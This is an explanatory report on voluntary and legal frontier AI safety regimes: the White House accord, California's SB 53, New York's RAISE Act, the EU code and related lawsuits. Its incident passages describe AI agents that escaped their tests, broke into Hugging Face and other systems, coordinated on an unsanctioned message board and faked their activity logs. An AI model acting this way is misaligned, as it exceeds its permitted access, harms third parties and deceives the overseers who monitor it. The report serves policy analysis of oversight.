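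The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, after a run of security failures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

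### The four commitments

The text is less than 400 words long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it, including the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

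| Layer | What the company agreed to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems | How serious a risk must be before the company acts |
| Internal monitoring | Empower a team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule managers |
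| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | What the auditor can see and what standard it applies |
| Board oversight | Give an independent committee of directors the job of receiving reports from all these people and ensuring that problems are fixed | What counts as independent |

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Suppose an AI company decides to keep models under test off the internet. Its engineers build the barrier, a separate internal team tries to get through it, and then an outside auditor tries too. If the barrier fails, both the auditor and the managers responsible tell the directors, who must make sure someone repairs it.

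The last step may be the most useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, people at OpenAI already saw the danger but needed a way to reach someone above the executives, which a board committee could provide.

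The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice. The accord could therefore become more specific over time, but the companies would write the details.

### What the text leaves out

The accord has no penalties and no one to impose them. Trump called it "morally binding." Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the president listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is probably the most likely enforcer, because it polices deceptive business practices. It would have an easier case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than against one whose controls were not "robust," a word the accord doesn't define.

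The accord also has no audit standard. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules that the company didn't write. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what they are intended to do, so it could pass with weak controls that work reliably. The chemical industry's certificates had a similar flaw because they covered management systems but not emission levels. Vidovic and colleagues found that the certificates had no discernible effect on pollution.

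The promise about hacking is an exception because it concerns a result. Outsiders can sometimes tell when it has been broken, since the owner of the hacked system may notice the intrusion.

Nothing in the text gives the auditor, the internal team or the directors the power to stop a release. The internal team and the committee must ensure that problems are "remediated," which might sometimes mean delaying a model, but the decision stays with the company. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger because they included a promise to stop that was tied to risk thresholds. The accord provides for more checking than the Seoul text, but it restrains companies less because it has no thresholds.

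The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them. The companies wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but anyone who can't see an audit has to rely on the company's description of it, much as people living near a nuclear plant have to trust INPO's secret ratings.

### Who wrote it and who signed

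The idea came from one of the companies, Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), and then circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

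Zuckerberg and Huang signed, as did Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so later government statements list SpaceX instead.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the lunch. Both companies had joined the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments and had published safety frameworks. Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so its absence leaves a noticeable gap. All six signatories are American, which leaves out every Chinese and European developer.

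An accord that competitors can agree on in about a week is unlikely to require much that is new to them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them, so the accord may add little to those steps beyond the president's signature.

### The deadlines announced in December

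The accord had no dates at first. On 15 October a White House task force on AI adopted its charter, and on 3 December it met the six companies and agreed a timetable. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out what each company has now promised, based on a White House statement:

| What the company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
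| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have the board's independent committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every deadline in the table and still have no completed audit a year later.

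The order of the dates is also a little odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the company needs to have minimum standards. The auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but would then be checking controls it had helped design.

As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed. Outsiders should be able to see whether each company has announced a roadmap and which auditor it has hired, if it names one. They won't be able to see how good the internal standards are or what the directors discuss unless the company tells them. The final promise is the weakest, since a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting.

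It isn't clear who will follow up. The task force has a 120-day window (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If that runs from the October meeting, it closes in mid-February, less than two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability", cybersecurity and biosecurity. That report could supply some of the detail missing from the accord.

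### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have already given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

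In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has access** | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| **What they can see** | Much of what an employee can | What falls within an agreed scope |
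| **Right to publish** | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, independently |
| **What the company can do** | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

These arrangements go well beyond the accord, which contains no promise about access or publication. They are the closest that AI companies have come to outside verification, because the assessors can compare a company's claims with evidence that isn't public. METR had shown the value of such evidence in August, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

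The restrictions on publishing could still matter. Some redactions are reasonable, since a report on how Anthropic protects its model weights could help a thief. But readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped a thief or embarrassed the company. Delays matter most just before a model's release. If assessors finish a critical report a week before a launch and OpenAI persuades them to wait a month, customers will have been using the model for three weeks before anyone outside reads the warning.

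Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but less authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't choose a different examiner. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and its main power is to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to count these arrangements towards the 31 December deadline, because the accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator." The other four companies also need one by that date. Few organisations have much experience of examining frontier models from the inside, and METR is already working at two rival companies. If there aren't enough qualified auditors, some companies could hire firms that know how to audit paperwork but not how to test a model.

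### Is it better than waiting for a law?

The main argument for the accord is that a law would take too long. Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and called consensus "elusive." Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

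The record of earlier technologies gives this argument some support. EPA took about eight years to write a reporting rule for nanomaterials, while the accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed document in about a week. But the accord was quick partly because it left the hard questions for later, including what an audit should cover. The time to the first completed audit would be a fairer measure of speed, and nobody has set a date for that audit.

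Supporters can also point to the closing lines, in which the signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering doing so. If the steps become law, the companies will already have teams and auditors in place, and legislators will be able to see which arrangements worked.

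The White House used firmer language in 2023, when it called that year's commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations." Congress did not then pass a general AI safety law. Trump has continued to oppose federal legislation, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. By Segerson's reasoning, his opposition weakens the companies' main reason to do more than the minimum.

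Critics object that the companies are policing themselves. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). He considered the audit the strongest part of the accord but said it would not stop incidents like the recent ones. Still, he thought companies could not simply ignore a public code while calls for regulation were growing.

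Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and does not have to tell its competitors the result. Musk, who signed it, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework." Peer review of that kind would arguably be better than what the accord requires. Nuclear utilities do something close to it through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their chief executives see the results.

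Lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." A company that fears such claims has a financial reason to want controls that work. But it may also have a reason to keep an auditor's questions narrow, because a written warning it ignored could be used against it in court.

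Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Audits do little to change the race. A company that holds back a model after finding a problem still bears the delay alone, since the other signatories have not promised to wait.

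## How voluntary AI promises are becoming enforceable

The companies that signed the accord wrote that its steps might one day become law. Some of their earlier promises have already become law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, as companies promised at Seoul, and to follow it. The European Union lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they comply with its AI Act. US regulators and state attorneys general can also treat a misleading safety claim as a deceptive business practice, even if no law required the company to make it.

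### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

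Legislators took the central idea from the companies. They found that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but that some were not reporting enough. Much of the law therefore resembles the promises of 2023 and 2024:

| What companies had promised | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
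| Stop if they can't keep risks below the thresholds | Nothing, unless the company's own framework says it will stop |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Describe the protections in the framework and follow them |
| Have outside experts test models | Explain how the company uses outsiders, and how far they were involved with each new model |
| Report what models can and can't do | Publish each new model's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments |
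| Share information about risks with governments | Report critical safety incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from models used internally |

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue. Suppose the developer has promised in its framework to delay a release until a safeguard is ready, and the delay would cost $50 million. The fine alone would not make it wait, although the damage to its reputation might.

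Companies also decide what their frameworks say. SB 53 makes a company keep the promises in its current framework, but the company can weaken them at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The law does help whistleblowers by banning retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers and by requiring large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

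### What legislators removed

SB 53 replaced a much stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was a reason to change which models the bill covered, but a weaker reason to drop its safeguards. SB 53 itself became weaker in its last weeks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains:

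| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside audits** | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Not required |
| **Releasing a model with unreasonable risks** | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

Under SB 1047, a company whose model cost $200 million in computing could have faced a $20 million penalty for a first offence. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, made the assessments of internal models confidential, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee says the changes were meant to address the concerns of opponents, who included several technology trade groups. Anthropic supported the bill.

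The committee had chosen 2030 for the audits to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Six companies have now promised the White House that they will engage an outside auditor by the end of 2026, more than three years before the bill would have required it. However, they have no legal duty to let the auditor see anything in particular.

### The incidents SB 53 missed

California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

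Under the law's definition, theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and nothing close to that much damage.

The fourth type of incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must not happen in a test designed to provoke it. METR's investigation, published after the hearing, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, so this type of incident at least arguably applied. The state has not taken that view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that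 the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The gap may be large. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this through an investigation, which is a slow way to learn of a risk that may be growing.

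Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress, but SB 1047 did require audits, which might have exposed the weak barriers around OpenAI's tests. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Like the DNA manufacturers that want compulsory screening, OpenAI may gain from a law that also binds its competitors.

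There has been little sign of enforcement. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework, which would violate SB 53. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A company that writes its own rules can benefit from writing them unclearly, unless a court settles what they mean. In August the chair of the Assembly committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

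From January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Very few reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because AI might be safe, companies might not be reporting, or the definition of an incident might be too narrow.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a final one in March 2026. The final version copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue and its requirement that large developers publish a framework and comply with it. The law firm Davis Polk identifies several differences between the two laws.

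New York's law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will pay for the office. The department can write regulations, so it could make the duties more specific without new legislation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protections.

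The definition of an incident is essentially the same as California's, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report, however short the deadline.

New York also weakened its law before finalizing it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not. Both states turned promises to publish and report into law but left out a general duty to hold back a dangerous model. Companies had been weakening their own promises to hold back such models in their frameworks.

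The two laws may still improve with experience. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue that the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. They say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also note that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

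### Federal attempts to displace state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has not imposed comparable duties of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

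An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to overturn it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act. As of November 2026, SB 53 was still in force.

Supporters of a single federal law have a reasonable case, because a model released in California is usually available in every other state and companies would find one set of rules easier to follow. Both state laws let regulators accept incident reports made under an equally strict federal rule, but no such rule existed when New York finished its law. If the federal government displaced the state laws before adopting one, companies would mostly be back to voluntary promises such as the White House accord.

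In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. It would go much further than SB 53, because someone outside the company would examine the model before the public could use it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

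### The European code of practice

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Since August 2025, its AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

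The Act describes these duties only in general terms, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, signatories must write a framework much like the one companies promised at Seoul. But they must also give the Commission's AI Office the framework and a report on each model, so officials can compare what a company planned with what it did.

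Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, at least until formal European standards replace it. Other companies have to show compliance another way and may get more questions from the AI Office. In terms of Segerson's model, the probability of regulation is 100%, so a company mainly has to decide whether the code is the cheapest way to comply.

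Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta's refusal matters less than it would for a purely voluntary programme such as Responsible Care, which a chemical company could escape by leaving its trade association. The AI Act still applies to Meta unless it keeps its models out of Europe.

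The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could therefore face a €600 million fine, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how strictly the Commission will use these powers.

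Pasqua describes soft law as a way to test ideas before legislators make them binding. Soft law can also supply the details of a law that has already passed, as the voluntary code of practice does for the AI Act. Many of the code's details resemble practices that companies had developed for themselves.

### When a misleading promise breaks the law

Laws against deception predate AI and do not require legislators to decide what a safe model is. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that the FTC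 later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC can use evidence from a subpoena, which is not itself an accusation, to allege deception if a company made a misleading claim that mattered to customers. Whatever the company said, the FTC can also allege an unfair practice if the company caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of either kind, but it can obtain an order that tells the company what to do and seek fines if the company disobeys. Such an order could make a vague public promise precise and binding.

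State attorneys general have gone further and sued. Florida was the first, in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in its complaint, and the California suit of November 2026 includes some of the same types of claim:

| Type of claim | Depends on a misleading statement? | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or unfair business practices | Only if the claim is deception | Four counts | Yes |
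| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Yes | One count | |
| Negligence | No | Two counts | |
| Product liability | Not usually | Two counts | |
| Public nuisance | No | One count | Yes |

At most half of Florida's counts against OpenAI depend on what the company said. Those counts mainly concern its assurances that ChatGPT was safe for ordinary users, especially children, rather than its promises about catastrophic risks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight more states sued that month with similar allegations. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections."

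California's suit deals more directly with the subject of the frontier AI commitments. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them closely, although it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The office also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. These allegations remain unproven. If the court accepts them, the case will show that a company can be liable for misdescribing its safety practices even when SB 53 did not require it to report the resulting incident.

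The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's statements about safety. It is based on the allegation that the company's tests endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The cover page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over violations of other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53.

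### The antitrust suit

Some officials punish companies for doing too little about safety, but companies can also be sued over claims that they coordinated on it. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

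The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Competitors may reach the same opinion separately, and US law generally lets them ask the government for regulation together. But if they did agree to delay their products, a safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said led to low prices and unsafe buildings. The Court held that the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

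This is a problem for the conditional promises AI companies made in mid-2026, when they said they might pause if their competitors did too. They would have to discuss such a pause with one another to make it work. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

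The evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation on AI safety is mixed. Amodei's request suggests the legal risk was a real concern. Antitrust law was also one reason the chemical industry was reluctant to punish members that ignored Responsible Care. But 11 days after the suit began, four companies facing it joined the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The suit is about slowing down, which the accord did not ask anyone to do. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its next training run in November. This fits the idea that antitrust law discourages joint pauses more than shared standards, though Anthropic may have had no willing partner.

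Two weeks before the suit, Wiener and state legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An agreement under government supervision would probably be legally safer than a private one, particularly if Congress authorised it.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

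A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring every large developer to publish a framework that covers ten subjects, from cybersecurity to internal use. But the law doesn't set how strict the framework must be, so a cautious lawyer could cover all ten subjects with weaker commitments.

Some evidence fits this pattern. Soon after SB 53 made frameworks binding, Anthropic removed its promise to pause and called its new safety goals "nonbinding." The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gave every developer a reason to remove wording that critics could use against them.

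But the timing is weak evidence of cause. Anthropic gave other reasons, mainly competition and the lack of clear evidence of danger, and OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, before California passed the law. Companies have also promised more reporting since then, which is hard to explain if they mainly feared being held to their word. Competition explains both changes at least as well as liability does, because reporting burdens a company much less than pausing.

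Promising less also gives limited protection. A company large enough to be covered by SB 53 would break the law if it had no safety framework, and saying nothing is no defence against claims of negligence or nuisance. The incentive to say less is strongest for promises that go beyond what the law requires, such as a commitment to stop, because a company can legally leave them out but may be sued if it makes them and doesn't keep them.

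## Which design features went with success

The AI accords and laws are too new to show which design features work, so the table below compares eight older programmes. Each row gives a rule, and "yes" means the programme met it. A question mark after an answer means the evidence is thin or disputed, and a question mark alone means there is too little evidence to say. The table describes Responsible Care as it was before certification became compulsory. It describes DNA screening as it was before the US policy of November 2026, except in the row on hardening.

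| | Recombinant DNA | Embryo editing | Responsible Care | Chemical distributors | INPO | US nano reporting | DNA screening | Vehicle self-assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participation:** at least half of the firms or activity joined | Yes | ? | Yes? | ? | Yes | No | Yes? | No |
| **Compliance:** evidence beyond participants' own word suggests that most kept their promises | Yes? | Yes? | ? | Yes | Yes? | ? | No? | ? |
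| **Credibility:** the public could see such evidence | Yes? | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Hardening:** a binding rule with similar content followed | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No? |
| **Specific duties:** the text shows what would count as a breach | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No |
| **Outside verification:** someone else checked, using non-public evidence | Yes? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
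| **Real sanction:** breaking the rules had actually cost someone money, membership or permission to operate | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes? | No | No | No |
| **Gatekeeper:** a funder, insurer or major customer could refuse those who did not comply | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes? | No | No? | No |
| **Backstop:** a binding rule existed or looked likely if the programme failed | Yes? | No? | No? | ? | Yes | No | No | No |
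| **Few firms, one reputation:** fewer than 50 firms, which the public judged together | No | No | No | No? | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Review date:** the programme started with a date for its review or end | No? | No? | No? | ? | No? | Yes? | No | No |

Some answers are doubtful because they depend on what one counts. Responsible Care's members made most of the chemical industry's output but owned only about a third of the plants, and its codes were so loose that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. Researchers are known to have violated the recombinant DNA guidelines only twice, but few people were looking for more violations. Britain's nanotechnology scheme would get the same answers as the American one, except that it never became binding. The stem cell guidelines, the DuPont framework and the European nanotechnology code are missing because nobody knows how many people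 followed them.

The recombinant DNA guidelines, the distributors' programme and INPO have the best evidence of compliance. All three had outside verification, a real sanction and a gatekeeper, and the other five programmes had none of these. Embryo editing also gets a "yes" for compliance, but this is misleading. Only He Jiankui is known to have ignored the 2015 statement, but his violation alone produced the outcome the scientists wanted to prevent.

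### Why eight cases are too few

Because verification, sanctions and gatekeepers occur in the same three programmes, the table can't show which of them mattered. The three are probably connected. The chemical distributors' association, for instance, expelled members for refusing audits that their suppliers wanted. Eight cases can also cover at most eight of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no features. Anyone who codes the cases knows how they ended, which makes it easy to find a "real sanction" in a success and overlook one in a failure.

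The cases can't provide a success rate either, because people tend to write about programmes that did unusually well, ended in scandal or concerned a famous technology. Suppose 20 of 100 programmes had worked, and historians had written about 15 of the successes but only 10 of the failures. The success rate among the 25 documented programmes would be 60%, three times the true rate. Even a random sample of eight would be too small for a useful estimate. If three of the eight succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

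### Lessons from other soft law

*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) examines what helped organisations put soft law into practice across a wider range of technologies. It draws on articles about environmental technologies, nanotechnology, information and communication technologies, and the life sciences.

*Soft law 2.0*, an overview from the same research programme at Arizona State University, describes the incentives that worked in the past: avoiding a stricter law, satisfying gatekeepers and protecting a reputation. Video game publishers, for instance, created their own rating system to keep the government from interfering. Independent certificates, rankings, labels or monitoring can strengthen the effect of reputation.

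These incentives closely match the backstop, gatekeeper and verification rows of the table. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the table and the Arizona State comparison both draw on cases from nanotechnology and the life sciences. The comparison is also qualitative, so it can't show how organisations would have behaved without the incentives.

*Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) draws 15 lessons from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and identifies eight "pillars" of governance, including transparency, public engagement, coordination and the protection of small firms. The pillars are a useful list of subjects for governments to consider, but they are not measurements of what made firms comply.

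The Arizona State team also built a database of 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. According to Brookings, only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The team counted staff training, internal committees and support from senior executives as mechanisms, so the share with outside verification or penalties is probably much smaller.

Most of the programmes were not designed to be enforced. Recommendations and strategies made up 54% of the total and principles another 25%. Only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, and 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans.

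The 30% figure is limited because an organisation may have procedures that it doesn't publish, or may announce an ethics committee and never consult it. The database gives equal weight to a company's internal guidelines and to the OECD's AI principles, which member governments adopted. It ends before the frontier AI commitments began. Because it records what programmes contained but not whether anyone complied, it shows that enforcement mechanisms were uncommon but not whether they worked.

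### What environmental programmes add

Research on voluntary environmental programmes can test some of these ideas, because governments have run hundreds of them and often measure pollution at individual sites. Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, reviewed this research and set out a framework for measuring a programme's impact. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, used the framework in a later review. In its simplest form it is:

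impact = participation × average effect on each participant

Impact is a harder test than coverage, which is participation multiplied by compliance. A firm that keeps a promise to do what it was going to do anyway adds to coverage but not to impact.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track shows how much participation matters. It offered public recognition and some regulatory relief to sites that promised to go beyond the law. At its peak it had about 575 members, out of hundreds of thousands of sites that could have joined. If the total was 200,000 and every member was of average size and halved its pollution, the programme would have reduced overall pollution by about 0.14%. But EPA's inspector general found that many members did not meet their commitments and that some had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average.

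Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which programmes with the greatest benefits attract the fewest members. Governments don't want to reward poor performers, so they set demanding conditions for entry, and few firms are willing to meet them.

Most estimates of the average effect are small, and they can vary greatly with the method. EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1988 and 1995. Khanna and Damon credited it with a 28% reduction in its first three years. Vidovic and Khanna later found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began. Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared once she left out two ozone-depleting chemicals, which firms had to phase out anyway under an international treaty.

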